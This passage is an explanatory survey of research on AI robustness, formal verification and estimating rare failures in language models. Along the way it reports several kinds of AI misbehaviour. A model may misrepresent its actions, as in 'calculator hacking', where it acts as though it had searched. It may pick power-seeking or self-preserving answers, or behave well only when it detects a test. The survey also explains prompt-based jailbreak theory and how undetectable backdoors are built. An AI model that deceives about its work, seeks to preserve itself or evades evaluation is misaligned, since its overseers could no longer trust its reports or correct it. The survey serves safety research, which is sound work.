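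Besides size, another difficulty is that words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. If each word of a 100-word request has ten acceptable substitutes, there are about 10¹⁰⁴ versions of the request. A certificate covering all of them still wouldn't cover most jailbreaks, because an attacker can surround the request with pages of new text that resemble none of these versions.

A robustness guarantee is harder to state for a chatbot than for an image classifier. For an image classifier, we only need to prove that the label stays the same when the image changes slightly, which doesn't require defining the object in the image. A chatbot should often change its answer when the request changes, so a useful certificate has to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones.

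### Data that make adversarial examples unavoidable

Some theorems support the claim that no model is reliable in the worst case. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues proved that for certain kinds of data, a tiny change can make any classifier mislabel almost any input.

To see how this can happen, suppose that each picture consists of 150,528 random numbers between 0 and 1, and that a classifier sorts pictures by whether the average is above one half. The average of so many numbers is almost always close to one half, so shifting every number up or down by 0.0022, about half a step on the 0 to 255 scale, can flip the answer for 99.7% of pictures. A more sophisticated rule wouldn't help much, because in a space with this many dimensions, most points in any region that fills less than half the space lie very close to its edge.

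*The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) restates the theorem as requiring a limit *U* on how densely the pictures of a class cluster in any part of the space. If *U* stays bounded as the number of dimensions grows, the probability that the classifier gets a picture wrong or that the picture has an adversarial example approaches 1. Real photographs may not meet this condition. If the photographs of a class fill a fraction *v* of the space, *U* is at least 1/*v*. Random pixels practically never look like a cat, so *v* is tiny for cats, and *U* could be so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also covers every possible classifier, including a person, so if people reliably classify photographs correctly despite tiny changes, photographs cannot satisfy its assumptions.

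Related theorems show that if a classifier makes at least some mistakes and the input space is sufficiently concentrated, most inputs lie near a misclassified one. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) tested how far this explains failures on real image data. It concluded that concentration isn't the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable, and that the theorems don't rule out more robust ones.

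A classifier can also refuse to answer whenever a picture is close to the boundary. An attacker who can make only small changes to the picture can then cause a refusal but not a wrong answer. With a safe margin, the classifier would refuse nearly all of the random pictures, though it might refuse very little on data with well-separated classes.

### Accuracy against robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) proves that in a fairly simple setting, a classifier must give up accuracy on ordinary inputs to become robust.

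Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs using one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue is right 95% of the time, and the attacker can't change it. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs. One weak clue is barely better than guessing, but the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak clue by 0.06 toward the other animal's average, a cat's weak clues look exactly like a dog's, and the average of all 10,000 is right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

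In this setting, no classifier can be both 99% accurate on ordinary inputs and robust. The strong clue is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, so a classifier that errs on at most 1% of ordinary inputs must follow the weak clues in at least four fifths of those cases. On 95% of attacked inputs, the strong clue is right and the weak clues are wrong. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the ordinary ones on which the strong clue is wrong, so it follows the weak clues just as often and is right on at most 19% of attacked inputs.

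The result depends on data whose best clues can be reversed by an attacker. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that standard image collections aren't like this and that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". If every picture of a cat is more than 2*r* away from every picture of a dog, then a classifier that chooses the class of the nearest possible picture is always right, even after a change of length *r*, because the altered picture is still closer to its own class. A robust and accurate classifier can therefore exist, but the argument doesn't show how to find it. The separation was measured in finite collections, so the measurements don't prove that all possible photographs are this well separated. Still, they suggest that the loss of accuracy from adversarial training is at least partly due to the training method.

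### Prompts that amplify rare behaviour

For language models, the best-known negative result comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P=\alpha P_{-}+(1-\alpha)P_{+}$$

Safety training makes α very small. But a prompt can raise the weight of the bad part, because a model that reads text typical of *P₋* will tend to continue it in the same way. If each sentence favours *P₋* over *P₊* by at least β on average, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, there is a prompt that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as *P₋*. Its length in sentences is

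$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\Big)$$

where ε is how close the model's average behaviour score comes to the bad part's.

Suppose α is one in a billion and ε is 0.01. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for models in the Llama family, so the attacker needs a prompt of about two to six sentences. If training makes the bad part another billion times rarer, the prompt needs only about four more sentences at β = 5. Rarity therefore gives very little protection against someone who can choose the prompt.

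In an experiment with Llama 2 13B Chat, the model turned to the bad behaviour after roughly the predicted three sentences, and an initial instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The researchers couldn't extract the real *P₋*, so they substituted a model they had trained to behave badly. They also tested only mild behaviours, such as disagreeableness.

The theorem requires *P₋* to behave badly after every prompt and its text to remain distinguishable from that of *P₊* however long the prompt becomes. Wolf and colleagues' summary, that the result covers any behaviour with a finite probability, is therefore too broad. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer one time in a billion, by pure chance, whatever the user writes. No prompt can make that failure more likely, because it doesn't come from a persistent bad component that a prompt could strengthen.

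The theorem also doesn't apply if a developer removes the bad behaviour completely, so that α is 0. Limiting prompt length works in principle, but a limit of five sentences would make most chatbots useless. Generating *n* answers and keeping the best one adds only ln(*n*)/β sentences to the prompt an attacker needs, or 1.4 sentences for a thousand answers at β = 5. A separate filter on the answers is more promising, because the theorem covers only the model's output before filtering. But the filter has to recognise every harmful answer, which brings back the problem of specifying what counts as harmful.

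### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly builds in a backdoor. Anyone with the key can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example by altering the last digits of the requested amount.

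Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction can add a backdoor to any model. It uses digital signatures, the method by which computers check that a message comes from its sender. Someone who can only query the model and doesn't have the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor. Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect all the parameters and training data. The company training the model follows the prescribed training exactly but tampers with the random numbers that start it. The researchers proved this stronger result only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. Both constructions rely on standard assumptions that certain problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

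Undetectable backdoors limit how well robustness can be certified. Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers. If someone can plant such a backdoor in its output, there is a second classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from the original but that has an adversarial example for every input. No efficient test can then certify the original as robust, because the same test would have to reject the backdoored one.

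Smoothing avoids this problem because it certifies the smoothed classifier rather than the one the company delivered. The radius formula holds for any *f*, including one with a backdoor, so the bank can add noise and get a robust classifier without knowing whether the original was safe. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence of this kind, which works only if the bank knows how large the secret changes can be. A company that knows how much noise the bank will use can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. The bank could instead supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the company ran the training correctly. This helps if the company provides only computing power, but much less if it also designs the training.

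An attacker who can only poison the training data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a training procedure that installs a trigger from labelled examples also learns the trigger from them. A defender with as many examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure, and so can reconstruct any trigger that can be installed this way. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. But the defender first has to collect inputs that set off the backdoor, and an attacker can make those very rare.

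### Theorems about every possible system

Some arguments use broader definitions, and their conclusions are easier to avoid. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, as trusted if people assume it is safe, and as artificial general intelligence if it always matches or exceeds human capability. They show that no system can meet all three definitions. A system that may decline to answer, which most users would accept, avoids the conflict because it no longer has to match people on every question.

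No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program is safe. A superintelligent system might run any program, so some people conclude that nobody can prove it safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, replies that the same reasoning would make all software unpredictable, even though a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Developers don't have to verify every possible program, because they can build one that they can verify.

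### The exchange on Christiano's post

In 2018, Christiano proposed improving worst-case performance through adversarial training, verification and transparency (understanding what goes on inside a model). He thought verification was difficult because networks are too complex for easy proofs and because nobody can write down what counts as a catastrophe. The second problem looked at first sight like the one that might be impossible to fix.

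Christiano suggested three partial answers, though he didn't think any of them would be enough by itself. Developers could train a slow but reliable model of the people overseeing the system and use it as the specification, so that verification would transfer its reliability to a faster model. They could also start with a narrow task for which a trusted model is feasible, then verify each stronger model against the last. Finally, they could verify without a written specification by giving the adversary more freedom than a real attacker has and checking that it still fails. Interval bounds work in a similar way, because they let the adversary choose *a* and *b* separately even when no real input produces both values.

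In the comments, a critic doubted that these methods could provide guarantees. To do so, adversarial training would have to find every way a system can fail. The critic accepted that developers might achieve this by giving the adversary enough extra information, but didn't see how they could know whether they had succeeded. The problem of specification alone seemed enough to rule out verification. Using one model as the specification for another could work in theory, but most verification methods need to query the specification freely and often, which takes a lot of computation if the specification is itself a large model. The critic thought transparency would add safety but not provide a guarantee.

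Christiano replied that if a specification is somewhat slower than the model, verification should take only somewhat more compute. The critic worried more that proving something about the worst case might take orders of magnitude more queries than training the model did, and that this gap would grow with the complexity of the environment. Christiano wasn't convinced that this holds in general. If the model's task uses almost all its capacity but the safety property is easy to satisfy, verifying the property might add little to the compute needed for training. He called a property easy if, for instance, a random network has it, or if every network is close to one that has it. The critic agreed that the compute needed for verification was not a clear obstruction.

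Avoiding malign failures might be such a property, since even a random network avoids them. However, developers want to certify a highly capable model, and a random network's harmlessness doesn't show that a safe version of that model lies nearby. Christiano's reply also deals mainly with the resources the proof requires. Someone still has to define a malign failure precisely enough to verify its absence, or build an overseer that recognises one every time.

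### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed to make such definitions explicit. A guaranteed safe system in their sense comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
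- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose an AI controls a power grid. The world model might be a set of equations describing how the grid responds to each command under a range of weather and demand. The specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of a major blackout. The verifier would then have to show that the controller stays within this limit in every situation the model covers.

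Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify that much confidence. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges, whose failure rate fell from about a quarter within a decade for those built in the 1870s to below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed better theory. The comparison is encouraging, but AI systems have opponents who study them for weaknesses, and bridges generally don't.

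The strongest guarantee the proposal covers is a formal proof for all inputs, and a weaker one is an estimated limit on the probability of harm that becomes more accurate with more computation. The guarantee applies to a whole system, which may include ordinary software and hardware as well as an AI. Engineers could therefore verify a simple backup controller that takes over when the AI proposes something unsafe, without proving anything about the AI's network.

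The world model is the weak point. If the grid operator later connects data centres whose demand changes faster than the model's equations allow, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the dangers. This may be achievable for a power grid, but the model for an assistant that talks to millions of people would have to include how people react to what they read.

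In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal has only moved the problem "around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades and that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the proposal's side, treats these as the two most substantial critiques. One defender of the approach argued that today's engineering standards are too low for a world in which powerful AI systems attack infrastructure, and that only proofs can cover every route open to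 a given class of attackers. That is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't answer the objection about the world model, since a capable attacker will look for routes that the model leaves out.

Progress since 2024 has mostly been in verifying software. The British research funder ARIA set up the Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as its first director, to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had cancelled its machine-learning strand because ordinary AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary skills. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure.

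In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million meant for machine learning had gone to tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks countries are less likely to agree soon to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers", an original aim of the programme. The new plan includes systems with neural networks, but its initial focus is cybersecurity, where a US defence programme showed a decade ago that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard.

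### What machine-written proofs change

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 places where data enter the libraries. They show that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

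These are worst-case guarantees over more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, far too many to test. They show that the number of inputs doesn't by itself make a proof impossible, and that AI can greatly reduce the human labour that made such proofs rare. The guarantees still depend on a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

Neural networks are harder to verify than ordinary software. Programmers write software in parts, each with a purpose, and a proof can follow that structure. A trained network may have no comparable structure, so a proof that it never does something may have to cover an impractical number of cases. A better prover finds short proofs faster, but it doesn't help if no short proof exists. It may help more with what Ammann calls neural certificates. An example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a machine so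 that the controller always brings the number down, as a ball's height falls when it rolls into a bowl. Such a function proves that the machine settles down safely. It is much easier to check than to find, so an AI can search for one and a small trusted program can check it. This works for a network that controls a machine with known physics, but nobody has a comparable function for a chatbot's harmfulness.

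Someone still has to state the right property. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about the proof-checking language Lean, gives an example from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a careless version of the theorem is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this version as a well-formed statement but would never accept a proof of it. A statement that is true but isn't the intended one is more dangerous, because a prover can prove it and a hurried reader may mistake it for the intended result.

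Even a correct proof may establish less than readers expect. For about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code didn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Xena also describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. Checking that these lines express the conjecture is slow, but mathematicians agree on what the conjecture is, whereas there is no such agreement about when an AI's answer gives too much help to someone building a weapon.

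Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a software verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models because proofs have become easier to produce. Ammann expects the same shift, writing that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her programme therefore funds tools that help people examine specifications and find cases they overlooked.

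For now, proofs may contribute most to safety by verifying barriers that restrict what a model can reach. "No data leave this network except through this channel" is a property engineers can state and, with AI's help, increasingly prove. Such a barrier reduces the damage one decision by the model can do, even if nobody can prove anything about the model itself. But it can't stop the model from persuading someone on the other side to open the channel.

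## Estimating the probability of very rare failures

A developer who can't prove that a model never fails dangerously may still be able to show that it does so in fewer than one in a billion requests. Tail risk, the probability that harm exceeds a stated severity, is a target between the average and the worst case. It counts only severe failures, as worst-case research does, but weights each input by how often it occurs, as an average does. An input that almost nobody sends therefore adds almost nothing, even if it causes severe harm. Such small probabilities are hard to measure.

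### What plain testing can show

If a system fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent tests, it passes them all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of *p* that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

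The last column of the table applies this limit to a system that serves a billion requests a day, assuming the tests resemble those requests.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | 1 in 930 | 1.1 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The number of runs in the first row is realistic for a safety test. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never showed the fault under test in 2,800 runs. They point out that such a result gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it.

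One failure in *n* tests raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*. A tester who sees one failure in three billion tests therefore needs about 1.7 billion more without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a billion. Measuring the rate takes even more tests than putting an upper limit on it. To get within about 10% of the true value, the tester has to see about 100 failures, which takes about 100 billion tests if the rate is one in a billion.

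### Lessons from aircraft software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods can't establish failure probabilities as low as 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours, because the testing would take far too long. Under the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system fails at most once per billion hours requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would still need 342 years, and a change to the software could mean starting again.

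Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that engineers have found and fixed so far, still require too much testing. The second shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. The usual reliability calculation for this method assumes that the versions fail independently, and confirming that assumption at such low failure rates would also take too many tests.

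In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that the requirements for critical software were often at or beyond the limit of what engineers could achieve, and even more often beyond what they could demonstrate. According to their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they were responding to a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours or cycles. This is the same order of reliability as the US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

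Regulators have approved aircraft without such a demonstration. According to *Design for Validation*, the British aviation authority certified the Airbus A320 even though its head of avionics admitted that the authority couldn't fully verify the software. Ashmore (2014) later showed, in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doubted that this would be practical in every case.

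Three billion tests are more feasible for a language model than for an aircraft, since the company in the earlier example receives that many requests in three days. At a tenth of a cent to generate and assess each answer, the tests would cost $3 million. But the company would need three billion realistic requests before release, and would have to repeat the tests for each new model. Unlike most aircraft software, language models compute a probability for every word they might write, and researchers can use these probabilities to learn about answers that a model almost never gives.

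### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling means drawing answers from a substitute model that fails often, then correcting for the difference between the two models. For a request *x*, let *p(o|x)* be the probability that the model under test gives the answer *o*, and *q(o|x)* the probability that the substitute gives it. Let *h(o)* be 1 if a judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Angell and colleagues draw *k* answers from the substitute and estimate the probability of harm as

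$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(o_i\mid x)}{q(o_i\mid x)}\,h(o_i)$$

Suppose the model under test gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the substitute gives it half the time. Each time the answer appears in the substitute's samples, it counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. In 500 samples, it appears about 250 times, for a total of 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the model under test, the tester would see no harmful answer 95% of the time.

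Angell and colleagues build a substitute by changing the original model's internal state as it writes. They add a multiple of the difference between its average state on harmful examples and its average state on harmless ones, which makes harmful answers more likely. If they add too much, the substitute produces answers that the original would almost never give, from which they learn little about the original. They therefore mix the two models' word probabilities, or have the substitute write only the opening of each answer and the original write the rest. They choose the settings using a trial on a tenth of the requests.

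Angell and colleagues needed more than three million directly sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B to find that it answers 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once in 10,000 attempts, compared with 1.6% when it answers each request once. Importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless but leading questions, and it helped most where the bad answers were rarest.

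The main danger is that the substitute fails in different ways from the original. Suppose half of a model's harmful answers are of a kind the substitute almost never gives. The formula is still correct on average, but nearly every estimate from 500 samples will be about half the true rate. If the substitute misses nearly all the kinds of failure, the estimate will usually be close to zero.

Reichherzer and colleagues met this problem with a method that amplifies failures by reversing safety training. Their running example is a model trained to compare secret passwords without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison instead. For each possible next word *u*, they calculate how much the training changed its log-probability:

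$$d(u)=\log p_{\text{before}}(u)-\log p_{\text{after}}(u)$$

They then add α*d(u)* to the log-probability from before training and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. An α of −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the untrained one, and positive values push the model further in the unsafe direction. At α = 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, or 12.1%.

One way to get back to the trained model is to reweight these failures, as in importance sampling. The other is to extrapolate. The word probabilities in the failed runs also show how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. If this slope is *s*, the estimated rate at another setting β is

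$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P(\alpha)\,e^{s(\beta-\alpha)}$$

With a slope of 1.5, for example, the trained model's failure rate would be 12.1% × e^(−8.25), or about three in 100,000. This assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole range.

In 37 of 41 tests, the method's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. It needed about 1,000 labelled runs, plus an unlabelled scan that took little compute, to estimate rates down to about one in 100,000, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of runs. Reweighting worked better on short expressions that could go wrong in only one way. On longer programs with several kinds of failure, reweighting was sometimes far off, and extrapolation avoided the largest errors.

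### A chain of likelier events

Another approach, called splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of steps that are each fairly common. Let *F*₁, *F*₂, …, *F*ₘ be increasingly severe events, each of which includes all the later ones. The probability of the last is then

$$P(F_m)=P(F_1)\times P(F_2\mid F_1)\times\cdots\times P(F_m\mid F_{m-1})$$

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this to estimate how often random prompts make a model write far too much, which wastes computing power. Their method, RareTrap, needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose parameters are secret. They sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers. They then made small random changes to these prompts, keeping a change only if the new answer was still above the length threshold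 that those 100 answers had passed, until they had 1,000 prompts again. They repeated this with higher thresholds.

| Length of answer | Share of the previous group that reaches it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| 492 tokens | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,022 tokens | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2,243 tokens | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 6,000 tokens | 0.233 | 0.000233 |

Splitting took 3,700 queries, with 1,000 for the first group and 900 for each of the other three. The same number of random prompts would, on average, have produced fewer than one answer of 6,000 tokens. Splitting produced more than 200 examples to study, though many were closely related.

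Errors in the steps multiply, so if each of the four shares were 20% too low, the final estimate would be 59% too low. Eshra and colleagues' average estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases they compared, but they don't claim to have confirmed the method's accuracy for much rarer events.

Splitting also requires a measure of how close the model came to failing. If the failure is a 6,000-token answer, a 2,000-token answer is partway there, but a refusal may not show how close the model was to explaining how to make a weapon. Like the search through 30 yes-or-no choices, splitting depends on partial feedback, because without it there are no useful intermediate steps.

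### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

Jones and colleagues start with a modest set of queries and forecast the largest risk in a much bigger one. For each query, they estimate the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, even if it usually refuses. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests converting each probability into a score

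$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

For the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ should then fall roughly along a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*. The score that one query in *n* exceeds is therefore

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}$$

where *a* is negative. (The paper prints this formula with the sign of *b* reversed.) Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger values of *n*.

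Suppose the probability *p* that the riskiest query produces a harmful answer is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Those two points determine the line, and each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *p* by two thirds.

| Number of queries | Chance of harm from the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
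| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

A developer who had tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no harmful output. Yet the forecast is that a billion queries will include one that produces harmful output nearly half the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly by measuring the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all combinations of query-set sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer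 to release an unsafe model.

They also forecast how often different instructions from a developer would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. That is encouraging, though a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent.

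Nobody has tested the forecast in the last row of the table, which extrapolates from 1,000 queries to a billion. That is a millionfold increase, and the experiments covered at most a thousandfold. The line describes one population of queries whose risks rise smoothly. If a model has a separate flaw that one request in ten million triggers, 1,000 ordinary requests will almost certainly not reveal it, and the forecast will leave it out. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt.

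### Estimating without finding a failure

Wu and Hilton studied a simplified version of the problem, which they call low probability estimation. A formal rule generates random inputs, and the task is to estimate how often a small language model will choose a particular word, or token, as the most probable next one. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input, including Spanish words and fragments of computer code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to get nearly exact probabilities, then tested how well each method could estimate those between one in 100,000 and one in a billion using only 65,536 runs.

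Two of the methods used importance sampling, which here searches for inputs that lead to the rare word. The other two used activation extrapolation, which doesn't need an example of the failure. The better of the two records the model's final internal state for many ordinary inputs and splits each state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the rare word.

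Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method. The simplest method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the rare word's score and the highest score, was barely better than always guessing the same constant. But importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the function as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability, one in 2²⁵⁶.

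The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, wants to extend such reasoning to catastrophes. Suppose a detector calls an action catastrophic only if 20 features of the model's internal state are all unusually strong. If each feature is strong 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too low to measure by sampling. This estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. If a single cause, such as a decision to do harm, switches on all 20 features together, the true probability could be vastly higher.

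If the method worked, developers could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training because the developer has to find failures first, but activation extrapolation could reduce failures that nobody has found. By 2024, the center had not beaten importance sampling in its experiments, and it didn't know how to build a detector that would catch catastrophes without also flagging useful behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that more recent work has beaten random sampling at estimating some rare events by calculation alone, but only in networks with random, untrained parameters.

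### How to score an estimate

An ordinary measure of error is useless for very small probabilities. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.000001, but the developer who believes it may release a system that fails 1,000 times a day. Wu and Hilton used a score that depends on the ratio between the true probability *p* and the estimate *p̂*:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

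| Estimate | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 3.6 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 |
| Exactly right | 0 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 |
| 100 times too low | 94.4 |
| Zero | Infinite |

The case in the last row is a practical problem, because importance sampling often returns zero when it finds no failures. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, but fitting the adjustment required the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026, replaces this score with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

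That decision can change which method looks best. The same work introduces a version of splitting that searches a model's internal states instead of texts. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method won because its estimates tend to be too high. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous system may reasonably prefer that bias, though it would be a nuisance to someone who has to investigate every alarm.

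### Simulating a release

All these methods need a realistic set of inputs. OpenAI gets one by reusing its customers' conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new, unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations to test their predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

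When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Its predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, its predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates hardly changed.

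The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve customers, which they have since corrected. Tools are harder to simulate because their output can depend on files and services outside the conversation. In a test on coding agents, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools and gave it the original files, records of earlier tool use and other information. A model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones then mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the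 time, up from 11.6% without this information.

Simulation also makes tests harder for a model to detect. When asked whether a conversation was a test, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of runs from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model behaved well only when it detected a test, every estimate of the probability of rare failures would be too low.

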